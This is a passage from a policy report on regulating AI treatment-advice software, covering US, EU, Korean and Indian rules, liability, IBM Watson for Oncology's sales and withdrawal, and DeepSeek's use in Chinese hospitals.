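| Ranks several regimens, labelled for any physician | Doubtful under criterion 4 | Doubtful under criterion 4 |

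The new policy on single recommendations helps developers only when a single option is clinically appropriate, and Covington notes that FDA doesn't explain how to establish this. Guidelines often allow several regimens for the same cancer, as the Korean study of colorectal patients found. An oncologist would notice if software presented one of these regimens as the only choice, but a generalist probably wouldn't, and would have no alternative on the screen for comparison.

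Watson's green, orange and red options would count as a ranked list, which can meet the third criterion under both versions of the guidance. A developer of similar software could therefore have sought the exemption even under the stricter 2022 version. The main legal question for such software in both versions is whether its users can review the basis of its advice. Most chemotherapy decisions aren't time-critical, so the part of the guidance about time-critical decisions would rarely protect the patient either.

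### Objections from industry and on safety

Developers strongly disliked the 2022 guidance. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it had set a "dismal record for pushback". According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that it departed from the Cures Act. One objection was that FDA had read the plural "recommendations" in the Act as requiring a list of options in every case. Covington argues that this was hard to apply when only one treatment was appropriate. A developer might have had to add inferior options just to keep the exemption, which would be especially bad for a generalist.

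Gonzalez and Newberger also thought that the 2022 disclosure recommendations were almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. The 2026 version recommends less detail and warns against overloading the user. Shorter explanations may suit a busy physician better, but could leave out detail that an outside oncologist would need to find a fault.

Cooley objects to the emphasis on automation bias, for which FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper. One aeronautics paper is weak support for a rule about medicine, but newer studies have tested clinicians, including the chest X-ray experiment with radiologists and other physicians. FDA could answer the objection by citing such studies, which would also give it a reason to distinguish between users with different training.

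Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They accept that FDA sometimes regulated low-risk software too strictly, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* reports Makary as saying that FDA should get out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. Doctors' opinions are a weak safeguard when the doctors can't judge the advice. The health workers in Kano, for example, nearly always reported that the LLM had helped.

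The guidance also never discusses AI, Covington notes, although FDA presented it as an AI policy. An LLM can write a persuasive justification for a regimen, but the justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An oncologist can judge the regimen anyway, but a generalist could be worse off with a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the model's process than with no explanation at all.

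### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA has not changed its CDS policy since January, apart from a small correction on 29 January, but it has begun to consider generative AI separately. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's page on the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

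The paper comes closer to addressing the problem of hospitals without specialists than either version of the guidance does. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks whether software poses different risks when generalists rather than specialists use it. The agency also connects the user's ability to evaluate an answer to the independent review criterion in the Cures Act.

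FDA proposes to rate each function of a device on how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information to acting without supervision, and on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even though the software only provides information. Advice that names a chemotherapy regimen would presumably rank high too. FDA is considering a higher rating for advice to patients because they are less able to check it, and the same reasoning could apply to a generalist who receives advice about cancer.

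Developers would first test the finished product on standard cases, covering clinical knowledge, dose calculations, the handling of uncertainty and whether the software recognises when to refer a decision to a clinician. Clinical checks would follow, ranging from a study of old patient records to a prospective trial. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working clinic but its answers don't affect care. A shadow test in a hospital without specialists, with oncologists elsewhere judging the answers, would show how the advice performs on that hospital's incomplete records.

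FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to developers, strongly favours this. Complaints from hospitals without specialists would reveal little. But FDA also mentions repeating standard tests and having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, neither of which depends on the local doctor's knowledge.

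FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments and that FDA still had to develop its policy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt FDA's authority over software that does a doctor's work.

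### Device classes and human oversight in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Its Rule 11 places software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A wrong chemotherapy regimen can kill, so the case for class III is strong, although a developer might argue for a lower class by describing the intended use more narrowly.

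For devices in class IIa and above, a "notified body" (an independent body approved by a national authority) must assess the developer's evidence before sale. Developers must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training of intended users when they reduce the risk of mistakes, and their instructions must mention any special qualifications users need. So, as in the United States, the evidence needed depends on which users the developer names. A developer that names general physicians should have evidence that these physicians can use the software safely.

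The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, so treatment advice systems that use AI generally count as high-risk. A system that only applies rules its developers wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, but it is still a medical device.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

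The Act does not define the competence needed to oversee a cancer system. On a narrow reading, a general physician would be competent after a course on how the software works and when it tends to fail. On a broader reading, the physician must be able to tell when a recommendation is wrong, which for many cancers takes training in oncology. The broader reading fits Article 14 better, since the power to override advice is of little use to a physician who can't tell when the advice is wrong. The Pakistani trial also suggests that a course on AI is not enough to make up for bad advice.

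If courts and regulators adopt the broader reading, a hospital without oncologists could lawfully use a cancer system only with a competent outside reviewer. The narrow reading would allow many more hospitals to use it but would protect patients less.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them as follows:

| High-risk systems | New date | Health examples |
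|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 | Triage of emergency patients, pricing of health insurance |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | AI medical devices that need a notified body |

The August 2028 date therefore applies to a system that recommends cancer treatment. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed a separate revision of device law that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. If legislators accept that proposal, hospitals may never have to comply with Article 26 in its present form when they use such software. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

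### South Korea's classification of Watson

When several South Korean hospitals bought Watson for Oncology, the country's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had to decide how to regulate it. In its 2017 guidelines, the ministry decided that software that helps doctors find treatments in existing literature and guidelines is not a medical device. This included Watson, so the hospitals could use it without device approval.

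The classification fits poorly with how Watson worked. A doctor who looks up a guideline can see the recommendation and which patients it applies to, whereas Watson's green option was a judgement by its trainers.

Specialists limited the practical risk in Korea. The hospitals that published results had tumour boards, which often chose a treatment other than Watson's first choice. The classification did not depend on whether a hospital had such specialists.

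South Korea has since passed a separate act on digital medical products, which took effect in January 2025. In the same month, the ministry published guidelines for medical devices that use generative AI. Since January 2026, a general AI law has also required human oversight of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices. But much of this protection might not apply to a Watson-type system if the ministry still regarded it as a literature tool.

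### WHO guidance and Indian law

The World Health Organization's main guidance on LLMs, *Guidance on large multi-modal models* (January 2024), is not binding. It contains more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services. WHO warns that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors or leave difficult choices to a model. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for health care, and that independent parties audit models in large-scale use after their release. Such audits could make checks that a local doctor can't, but many poorer countries have few people who could carry them out.

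India, a lower-middle-income country where Manipal's oncologists used Watson, has binding rules. Since April 2020 it has treated software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Developers and importers need a licence, and the requirements depend on which of four risk classes the product is in. India has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a professional can review independently.

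India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines also forbid AI to counsel patients or prescribe drugs. AI may assist a registered medical practitioner, who must issue the prescription personally. China bars AI from generating prescriptions automatically in online care. These rules make a human responsible for each decision, but a doctor can be registered without training in the disease. A newly qualified Indian doctor with no experience of cancer could sign a regimen the software suggested and still comply with the guidelines.

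### Software sold across borders

Suppose an American company sells cancer software that is exempt under the Cures Act, and a hospital without oncologists in another country wants to buy it. The exemption means that the FDA did not have to examine the software. A salesperson might truthfully tell the hospital that the software doesn't need FDA approval, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the FDA had judged it safe.

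What happens next depends on the buyer's country. In the EU, the company would normally need a notified body's certificate, because the US exemption has no effect there. In India, it would need an import licence. A country with no rules for software, or no staff to apply them, might allow the sale without any review. The least tested products can therefore legally reach the hospitals least able to judge them.

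Approved software poses a different problem because many small regulators rely on decisions by larger ones. WHO encourages this to save scarce staff. EU governments issue certificates of free sale, which confirm that a product may legally be sold in the EU. Under India's 2017 rules, an importer with a free sale certificate from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada or Australia can obtain a licence without a clinical investigation in India.

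Relying on a foreign approval makes sense for a surgical instrument that works the same way everywhere. The safety of a treatment advice system depends much more on local patients, drugs and records, and on the person who reads the advice. If a European regulator approved the software for oncologists, that is little evidence that it is safe for a general physician to use. A regulator that relies on such an approval should at least check who the intended user is and require local validation.

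European oversight duties also apply mostly within Europe. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell systems in the EU, but a hospital in Mongolia that treats Mongolian patients doesn't have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26. An American company developed Watson, and a hospital in Bangkok adapted it before it reached UB Songdo. Because responsibility was spread over three countries, each regulator could reasonably have thought that most of the risk was for another regulator to handle.

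### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

The rules differ between countries, and courts have decided few cases about AI treatment advice. General legal principles still suggest how a court might decide a claim if the woman with the breast lump received the wrong regimen.

She could sue the physician for negligence, a failure to take the care the law expects of a reasonable doctor. In many legal systems, a generalist who takes on a specialist's work may have to meet the specialist's standard, or show that referral was impossible. Inexperience is a poor defence. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a 1986 case about a premature baby, the English Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor must meet the standard expected of the post. The junior doctor in that case had put a catheter in the wrong blood vessel, but the court cleared him because he had asked a senior colleague to check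 his work.

A physician might argue that consulting the software was like consulting the senior colleague. The comparison is weak, because the colleague was qualified, could examine the patient and took responsibility for the answer. It would be stronger if a regulator had approved the software for generalists and no specialist was available. A court would probably also ask what a reasonable doctor in the same hospital would have done, and it might conclude that such a doctor would have followed the software.

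The hospital could be liable for its employee's negligence, and sometimes for its own, since it chose the software and allowed a doctor without cancer training to order chemotherapy. Evidence that it had never tested the software on its own records would count against it.

A claim against the developer is harder in the United States, where courts have not settled when software counts as a product for such claims. The "learned intermediary" doctrine also lets makers of drugs and many devices satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If courts applied it to treatment advice systems, they would be assuming that the doctor can understand and use the warning. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, most state-law claims fail against devices that have passed FDA's full premarket approval, but developers of software exempt from device rules do not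 get this protection.

The EU will make such claims easier for products sold after 9 December 2026. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the developer liable for harm from a defect even without negligence. A court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If someone else, such as the physician, contributed to the harm, that does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

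Even then, the patient has to show that the wrong advice caused the harm, which is especially hard in cancer care. Suppose the right regimen cures 80% of patients and the wrong one 65%. Of every 100 patients who get the wrong one, 35 are not cured. Twenty of those would not have been cured by the right regimen either, assuming that nobody benefits only from the wrong one. The probability that the error made the difference for any one of the 35 is therefore:

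(35 − 20) / 35 ≈ 43%

Many courts require a probability above 50%, so each of the 35 could lose the case even though the wrong regimen harmed 15 of them. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), ruling against a patient whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% because a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis. France and some US states allow compensation for the lost chance itself, which would give hospitals and developers more reason to prevent such errors.

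### What a disclaimer can do

Developers usually state that their software only supports the clinician, who remains responsible for the decision. Memorial Sloan Kettering gave much the same answer to criticism of Watson. The legal effect of such a statement depends on its purpose.

Under device law, a disclaimer helps to describe the software's intended use but can't settle it. Innolitics reports that FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Under the Cures Act, telling clinicians that they must use their own judgement would not be enough if the software gave them no way to review its advice.

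In a contract, a disclaimer can shift costs from the developer to the hospital. It generally can't remove the rights of a patient who never signed the contract, and the EU directive forbids developers to exclude their liability to injured people with a disclaimer. In an American negligence case, a disclaimer could still help the developer by showing that the physician had been warned.

The disclaimer could also damage the hospital's defence. If the contract requires a qualified clinician to check every recommendation, and the hospital has nobody who can check cancer advice, the patient's lawyer can use the disclaimer as evidence that the hospital knowingly used the software without the safeguard the developer required.

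## How hospitals, insurers and the market responded to Watson

IBM could sell Watson for Oncology in the United States and South Korea without running a clinical trial, so hospitals had to judge for themselves whether it was worth the money. A few tested it and decided not to buy it. Others bought it, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its advice. Demand later fell, and IBM withdrew the product about six years after sales began.

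### What buyers paid for

In 2017 Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, told STAT that IBM charged hospitals $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. At those rates, Konyang University Hospital would have paid about $56,000 to $279,000 for the 279 patients for whom it reported using Watson, although it may have negotiated different terms. According to STAT's article, which Scientific American reprinted, some hospitals also paid for consultants, and linking the software to electronic records was expensive. Hospitals that didn't link it needed more staff time instead.

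In a talk reported by Korea Biomedical Review (2017), Shin Soo-yong, a professor at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, advised hospitals to set up proper electronic record systems before hurrying to buy Watson. His advice applies especially to small hospitals, since the software could only work from the information that staff gave it.

A busy hospital with oncologists could still get something useful from paying for Watson. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Watson could offer a quick second opinion on those five, which an oncologist would then read.

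In China, hospitals bought the system through an intermediary. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Watson Health to be used in 21 hospitals in China* (2016) reports IBM's first partnership there, with Hangzhou CognitiveCare, a company founded seven months earlier. CognitiveCare would handle sales, service and customer support. It would also adapt the doses to Chinese guidelines and translate some of the material, because the software was available only in English. The 21 hospitals included two large cancer centres, in Guangzhou and Shanghai, and a maternal and child care centre. Oncologists at a cancer centre could check whether CognitiveCare had adapted a dose correctly, but a hospital without oncologists would have had to trust the company that sold it the software.

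UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital with no oncologists, may never have decided separately to buy Watson. Its majority owner, Bumrungrad, ran its own Watson programme in Bangkok and adapted the software there.

Some buyers did not understand that Watson's recommendations came from the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and that its training did not use patients' outcomes. The Chinese announcement said that Watson based its recommendations on text that included over 300 journals and 200 textbooks. Robert Garrett, the chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the software, told STAT he understood that the database covered how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had been most effective.

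### Why IBM had little reason to run a trial

When STAT published its investigation in September 2017, the only studies of Watson for Oncology were conference abstracts. All but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Most measured concordance. The journal papers from South Korea, China and Thailand came out later, when many hospitals were already using the system.

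Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who had written a book on AI in health care, told STAT that IBM was unlikely to run a trial because it was "too risky." Regulators didn't require one and hospitals were buying the system anyway, he said, so a good result would add little. But one showing only a marginal benefit would be very bad news for the whole company.

Choi's argument can be put as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that a trial has a favourable result, *G* the profit that a favourable result would add, *L* the profit that an unfavourable one would destroy, and *C* the cost of the trial. A seller who cares only about profit will run the trial if:

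*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *C*

Once hospitals are buying, *G* is small and *L* is large. Suppose a company earns $50 million from a product it sells without a trial. A trial would cost $5 million and have an 80% chance of a favourable result. The table compares this company's position with that of a company that is not allowed to sell until it has a favourable one. All figures are invented.

| | Already selling | Must run a trial first |
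|---|---|---|
| Profit without a trial | $50 million | $0 |
| Profit after a favourable result | $60 million | $60 million |
| Profit after an unfavourable result | $10 million | $0 |
| Average profit with a trial, after its cost | $45 million | $43 million |
| Average gain from running the trial | −$5 million | +$43 million |

The company that is already selling its product loses by running the trial, even though it is fairly confident in the product, because it would need to be more than 90% sure of a good result for the trial to be worthwhile. A company with doubts about its product has even less reason to run a trial, so hospitals are least likely to get trial results for the products that most need testing.

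IBM was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue had fallen for 21 consecutive quarters, its health division employed 7,000 people, and it considered health care a $200 billion market. STAT's interviews suggested that the company had rushed the product out to raise revenue without fully assessing how hard it would be to use in hospitals around the world.

Andrew Norden, one of IBM's deputy health chiefs until August 2017, defended the lack of a trial. He told STAT that doctors accept many practices without randomised evidence and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. But parachutes don't need a trial because they save nearly everyone who would otherwise die. A better chemotherapy regimen might raise the cure rate from 65% to 80%, and no doctor could see that difference without comparing many patients. The comparison with parachutes is a little more convincing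 for a hospital without oncologists, where the alternative may be a general physician's guess, but even there the benefit isn't obvious enough to assume. The Kenyan trial of an LLM for clinical officers had more than 9,000 patients and still did not show that their health improved.

Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought developers should have to prove safety and efficacy before selling such a system. In the invented example, such a rule makes the trial worth running. It would also delay a useful product, and the delay would matter most to patients with no oncologist.

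### Korean hospitals and the patients who left for Seoul

Pusan National University Hospital is in Busan, in the south-east of South Korea, and many people in the region take high-speed trains to Seoul for treatment. Korea Biomedical Review reported that in 2015 South Koreans spent 33.4 trillion won on medical care outside their own city or province, more than half of the national total of 64.8 trillion. Chung Joo-seop, who ran the hospital's precision medicine centre, said the hospital had introduced Watson in January 2017 to keep some of the region's patients from going to Seoul. The hospital paid for the software from its research budget. Patients all over the country called to ask about Watson.

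The software seems to have had little effect on treatment. Staff used it in limited ways, such as when doctors disagreed about a case. Chung said little had changed so far except that doctors were confirming their own decisions with Watson. The hospital could therefore use the software to attract patients while its own specialists still chose the treatment, which made the purchase fairly safe.

Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, the first Korean hospital to adopt Watson, openly treated the purchase as part of its brand. In *Gil Medical Center develops AI, robots, IoT wards*, Yang (2018) interviewed Kim Young-bo, the neurosurgeon who had persuaded the hospital to buy Watson. Kim said that small hospitals once had to overcome Seoul's five largest to succeed, but that now "a fast fish eats a slow fish". Gil had secured the title of "the first hospital to use Watson" and bought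 a humanoid robot called Pepper. It also planned hotel-like rooms inside its Watson Center where cancer outpatients could have treatment and talk to the robot.

Six hospitals outside Seoul that used Watson, including Gil, Pusan and Konyang, then formed a consortium to compete with the large hospitals in and around the capital. According to Korea Biomedical Review, its chairman, Lee Uhn of Gil, told reporters that some people had accused the hospitals of trying to do business with cancer patients, but that serving the public was one of their important goals. He said AI would strengthen patients' trust in regional hospitals, which would relieve overcrowding in Seoul and reduce unequal access to care. Some patients would benefit from treatment near home if it was as good as treatment in Seoul.

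Hospitals gain reputation from safe advice only if patients can tell it from unsafe advice. Patients could see whether a hospital had Watson, how long the journey was and how the staff treated them, but not whether a regimen suited their cancer. In one news release, Konyang reported high patient satisfaction but only 50% agreement between Watson and the hospital's doctors on stomach cancer. DiSanzo cited patients who said Watson had given them peace of mind, but they could have felt the same about bad advice.

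The marketing also exaggerated the studies' findings. An advertisement on Bookimed, a medical tourism website, promises foreign patients an accurate diagnosis and the most effective treatment at Gil, and claims that Watson is "96% accurate". That figure matches the highest concordance rate STAT had heard of for some cancers, so the advertisement may have presented agreement as accuracy.

Patients' demand for Watson could even weaken doctors' review of its advice. Almost every patient followed Watson when it disagreed with the doctor, according to *인공지능을 활용한 의료행위와 환자의 법적 구제수단* (이, 2018), a Korean law article on patients' legal remedies when doctors use Watson. If that is typical, an oncologist who rejected bad advice would still have had to persuade the patient, who might have chosen the hospital because of Watson.

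Hospitals have some commercial reasons to care about safety. If a patient had died after bad advice, the scandal would have damaged a brand built on Watson. But a scandal requires someone to recognise the mistake, and the consortium's hospitals, which had specialists, were much better able to recognise one than UB Songdo was.

### Three refusals

Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson on local cases and dropped the project after its oncologists agreed with the software only about a third of the time. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that includes the oncology department, told STAT that IBM relied too much on American studies and too little on large international and European ones. Researchers in the Netherlands told STAT that hospitals there had avoided Watson for a similar reason.

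The Danish test was a sensible way to decide whether to use Watson. The hospital learned how the software performed on its own patients before depending on it, and its oncologists could explain the disagreements. The test could still have led the hospital to reject a useful product, because a low concordance rate doesn't prove that advice is bad. A hospital without oncologists would have to bring some in to run the same test.

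MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston took much longer to give up on a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, its own system that it was developing with IBM. IBM told STAT that it was separate from Watson for Oncology. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million, much of it on outside consultants, before cancelling the partnership in February 2017. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* puts the cost at $62 million. People inside the hospital alleged overspending, delays and mismanagement, and an audit found several violations of procurement rules under the project's leader, Lynda Chin, who had left before it collapsed.

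Chin told STAT that her team spent countless hours teaching the machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and different styles of writing. The team also had too few patients to learn from. She said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer was "still not a very big number" for finding which groups of patients respond to a drug and which suffer its side effects. A similar project at the University of North Carolina also began badly. Advisory Board quotes Norman Sharpless, who led the cancer centre there, as saying that its doctors and IBM's technologists "talked past each other for about a year".

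The collapse of the Houston project shows that a leading cancer hospital could spend three years on such a system before deciding that it wasn't worth continuing. It doesn't show that either the Houston system or Watson for Oncology gave unsafe advice. A hospital that paid IBM by the patient could stop at much lower cost, but it would first have to recognise that it should stop.

The obstacle in South Korea was that national insurance paid no separate fee for Watson's advice, so hospitals had to cover the cost themselves. One of the consortium's three commissions was to prepare the case for a new payment for AI-based treatment. Song Seok-young of Daegu Catholic University Medical Center said the hospitals would try to have Watson recognised as a new medical technology, following the example of the United States, where the authorities paid for AI-based breast cancer scanning. The government's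 decision to treat Watson as a literature tool, which exempted it from device approval, may have made their case harder to argue.

Korea Biomedical Review's *Researcher proposes ways to reform health insurance amid 4th industrial revolution* describes a proposal by Shin Young-seok of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs. He wanted insurers to pay less for doctors' work and to introduce a fee for AI that could read data with a guaranteed level of accuracy, so that hospitals would adopt more products like Watson. The proposal tied payment to accuracy, but the fee could also have encouraged hospitals with few specialists to buy software that nobody there could check.

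The Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service (HIRA), the agency that assesses what national insurance should cover, issued its first guideline on AI in December 2019. *Health insurance coverage for artificial intelligence–based medical technologies* (Park, Park and Choi, 2021) discusses the policy from the viewpoint of radiology, the only field of AI the guideline covered at first. HIRA added pathology in December 2020 and temporary coverage for AI-based technologies in August 2023, according to the revision history in the guideline's 2023 edition, *혁신의료기술의 요양급여 여부 평가 가이드라인*. Software that recommends cancer drugs belongs to neither radiology nor pathology, and Korean hospitals were already losing interest in Watson by the end of 2019.

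The lack of a fee probably limited how many hospitals bought the software, regardless of the quality of its advice. It had less effect on hospitals that hoped to earn the money back from extra patients. Payment remains a barrier for other products. The Asia Business Daily's *Even After Development and Approval, the Reimbursement Barrier Remains... Companies Collapse* reported in June 2026 that hospitals could still lose money by adopting AI and other digital technologies.

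An insurer could pay for the evidence that IBM had little reason to produce. ISPOR's *Korea Health Policy News Update* (2023) lists draft Korean fees for digital therapeutics, which are software that treats patients directly. A doctor would receive 5,230 won (about $4) for prescribing one and 16,130 won (about $12) for evaluating its effect. A similar fee for treatment advice systems could pay an outside oncologist to review what happened to the patients. Paying the local physician to do this would achieve much less, because that physician might not recognise a wrong treatment.

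### Falling sales and withdrawal

Watson continued to grow for a time despite bad publicity. In September 2017 STAT counted more than 50 hospitals with agreements to use Watson for Oncology, only two of them in the United States. By mid-2018 IBM claimed 230, though the two counts may have used different definitions. But potential clients were already backing away because of the consulting costs, according to a report by the financial firm Jefferies that STAT cited.

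In June 2019 the software was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals, according to *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* (Song, 2019). Konyang nevertheless bought Watson for Genomics, a related product that interprets genetic tests. It justified the purchase by citing a study of 1,018 patients in which the software agreed with physicians 99% of the time and found treatment options they had missed in more than 300 cases. Two years after first buying Watson, Konyang was therefore still relying partly on concordance with physicians.

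Other parts of IBM's health business were losing customers too. IBM had bought Explorys, a health data company, in 2015. According to Communications of the ACM, Explorys customers began to cancel contracts in 2017, and many more did so in 2018, as they realised that IBM would never deliver its planned improvements, something they could see without medical training.

IBM then withdrew the products one after another. It stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery because of poor financial results but kept serving the pharmaceutical companies already using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery*. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology, according to Lohr's (2021) New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, as quoted by Slashdot. Telehealth and Telecare Aware dates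 the end of both products to 2020. By then IBM had spent more than $4 billion acquiring health companies.

In 2022 IBM sold its Watson Health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, which made it a separate company called Merative. Watson for Oncology was already off the market. No regulator is known to have ordered its withdrawal, and most accounts attribute the decline to cost, unmet expectations and weak business results.

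### After the software was gone

When IBM withdrew Watson, hospitals with oncologists lost a second opinion. UB Songdo's doctors had reportedly followed the software's advice for almost every cancer patient, so they would have needed another way to choose treatments. There seems to be no public account of when they stopped using Watson or what replaced it, and they may have stopped before IBM withdrew it. They may have sent patients to the nearby national cancer center, consulted Bumrungrad's oncologists in Bangkok, hired an oncologist or gone back to deciding alone.

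The hospital probably couldn't have kept an old copy running, because IBM supplied Watson through the cloud. An old copy's advice would also have become more outdated every month.

The withdrawal could also have made past mistakes harder to find. Kim Young-bo of Gil had praised Watson as a possible medical record system that stored patients' information and treatment results. If a hospital used it that way and kept no other copy of the records, an oncologist who wanted to check the old recommendations might have nothing to review.

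Bookimed's page advertising Watson treatment at Gil displays a hospital ranking from 2021, so it was apparently still online after IBM had discontinued the software. Patients who read the page had no easy way of knowing this.

### What the market corrected

Hospitals with oncologists could see that Watson's advice was often either nothing new or something their doctors would not follow, and could decide that it wasn't worth the fee. The same advice would have seemed more valuable to hospitals without oncologists, because more of it was new to their doctors. STAT found that institutions with fewer specialists did rely more on the recommendations.

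A hospital's own experience can also mislead it about safety. The earlier example of two invented hospitals shows how. The one with oncologists has an error rate of 5% and catches 80% of errors, while the one without has an error rate of 10% and catches 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Hospital A, with oncologists | Hospital B, without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 10 |
| Recognised by the staff | 4 | 2 |
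| Followed by the staff | 1 | 8 |

Hospital B gives the wrong treatment to eight times as many patients as hospital A, but its staff recognise half as many mistakes. If each recommendation carries the same risk, staff at hospital B have about a 36% chance of recognising no mistakes in the first 50 patients, compared with 13% at hospital A. A manager who decided whether to renew the contract based on the mistakes staff reported would therefore have less reason to cancel at hospital B than at hospital A.

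A hospital without oncologists can still benefit when other hospitals cancel. If enough of them do, the seller withdraws the product everywhere, as IBM did, and the hospital stops following bad advice it never detected. This protection is slow, since IBM sold Watson for Oncology for about six years. It is also unreliable, because hospitals with oncologists decide whether to keep the software based on its value to them. They might cancel a system that would have helped general physicians, or keep paying for one that is useful to oncologists but dangerous in hospitals without them.

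Even this indirect protection depends on the seller needing the fees. It largely disappears with free LLMs, because a hospital without oncologists can keep using them after every cancer centre has rejected them.

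## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals and clinics

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that anyone may download, modify and use commercially for free. Chinese hospitals began installing it within weeks. By early March at least 300 were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and other medical decisions, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, put the number at more than 830 by June. They relied mainly on hospitals' own news releases, which show that a hospital installed the model but not how often its doctors use it.

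### Installing a model without buying a product

A hospital that wanted Watson for Oncology needed a contract with IBM or, in China, with IBM's local partner. A purchase like that creates several occasions to ask for evidence, because the hospital may have to hold a tender, the seller has to make a case for the product, and an insurer may ask whether the advice is worth paying for. These checks were weak for Watson, but the prospect of paying did lead a few hospitals to test and refuse it.

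A hospital's IT department can install DeepSeek itself, without buying any medical software. The hospital still needs servers and may pay a company to connect the model to its records. But when it takes bids for the servers, it will compare their price and speed, not whether the model chooses the right chemotherapy.

Installing DeepSeek locally keeps patients' records inside the hospital. The model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, so a careful test remains valid for longer. But while Watson disappeared everywhere when IBM withdrew it, nobody can recall local copies of DeepSeek. If doctors in Shanghai discover a dangerous fault in one version, the company can't switch off the copies in other hospitals and may not know which hospitals to warn.

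The model is free, but hospitals have to pay to run it. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the yearly cost of each version and checked which versions hospitals had announced by March 2025. They searched the accounts of 20 top hospitals and ten others, most of them large but ranked lower. Six of the top hospitals named a version. One hospital in each group ran two versions, so it appears twice in the table. One of the study's listed affiliations is a company that builds medical models on DeepSeek.

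| Size (billions of parameters) | Estimated cost per year | Top hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 (full version) | At least 2 million yuan | 5 | 2 |
| 70 | 400,000 to 1 million yuan | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 100,000 to 300,000 yuan | 1 | 5 |

The smaller versions are different models, which DeepSeek made by training other companies' open models on the full version's answers, a method called distillation. Lv and colleagues expect only a slight loss of ability, but they did not test this on patients. A county hospital therefore can't judge how safe its 32-billion-parameter version is from a study of the full version. The Wire China, a news magazine, quotes the investor Esther Wong as saying that someone in the mountains will in theory get the same answer from a model as someone in Shanghai. That requires the hospitals in both places to run the same version and enter equally complete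 records.

### What the top 100 hospitals disclosed

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 highest-ranked hospitals up to late June 2025. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Use for diagnosis | 35 (60%) |
| Use for clinical notes | 29 (50%) |
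| Use for recommending treatment or drugs | 23 (40%) |
| An assessment before deployment | 21 (36%) |
| Results of that assessment | 13 (22%) |
| Risks and countermeasures | 5 (9%) |
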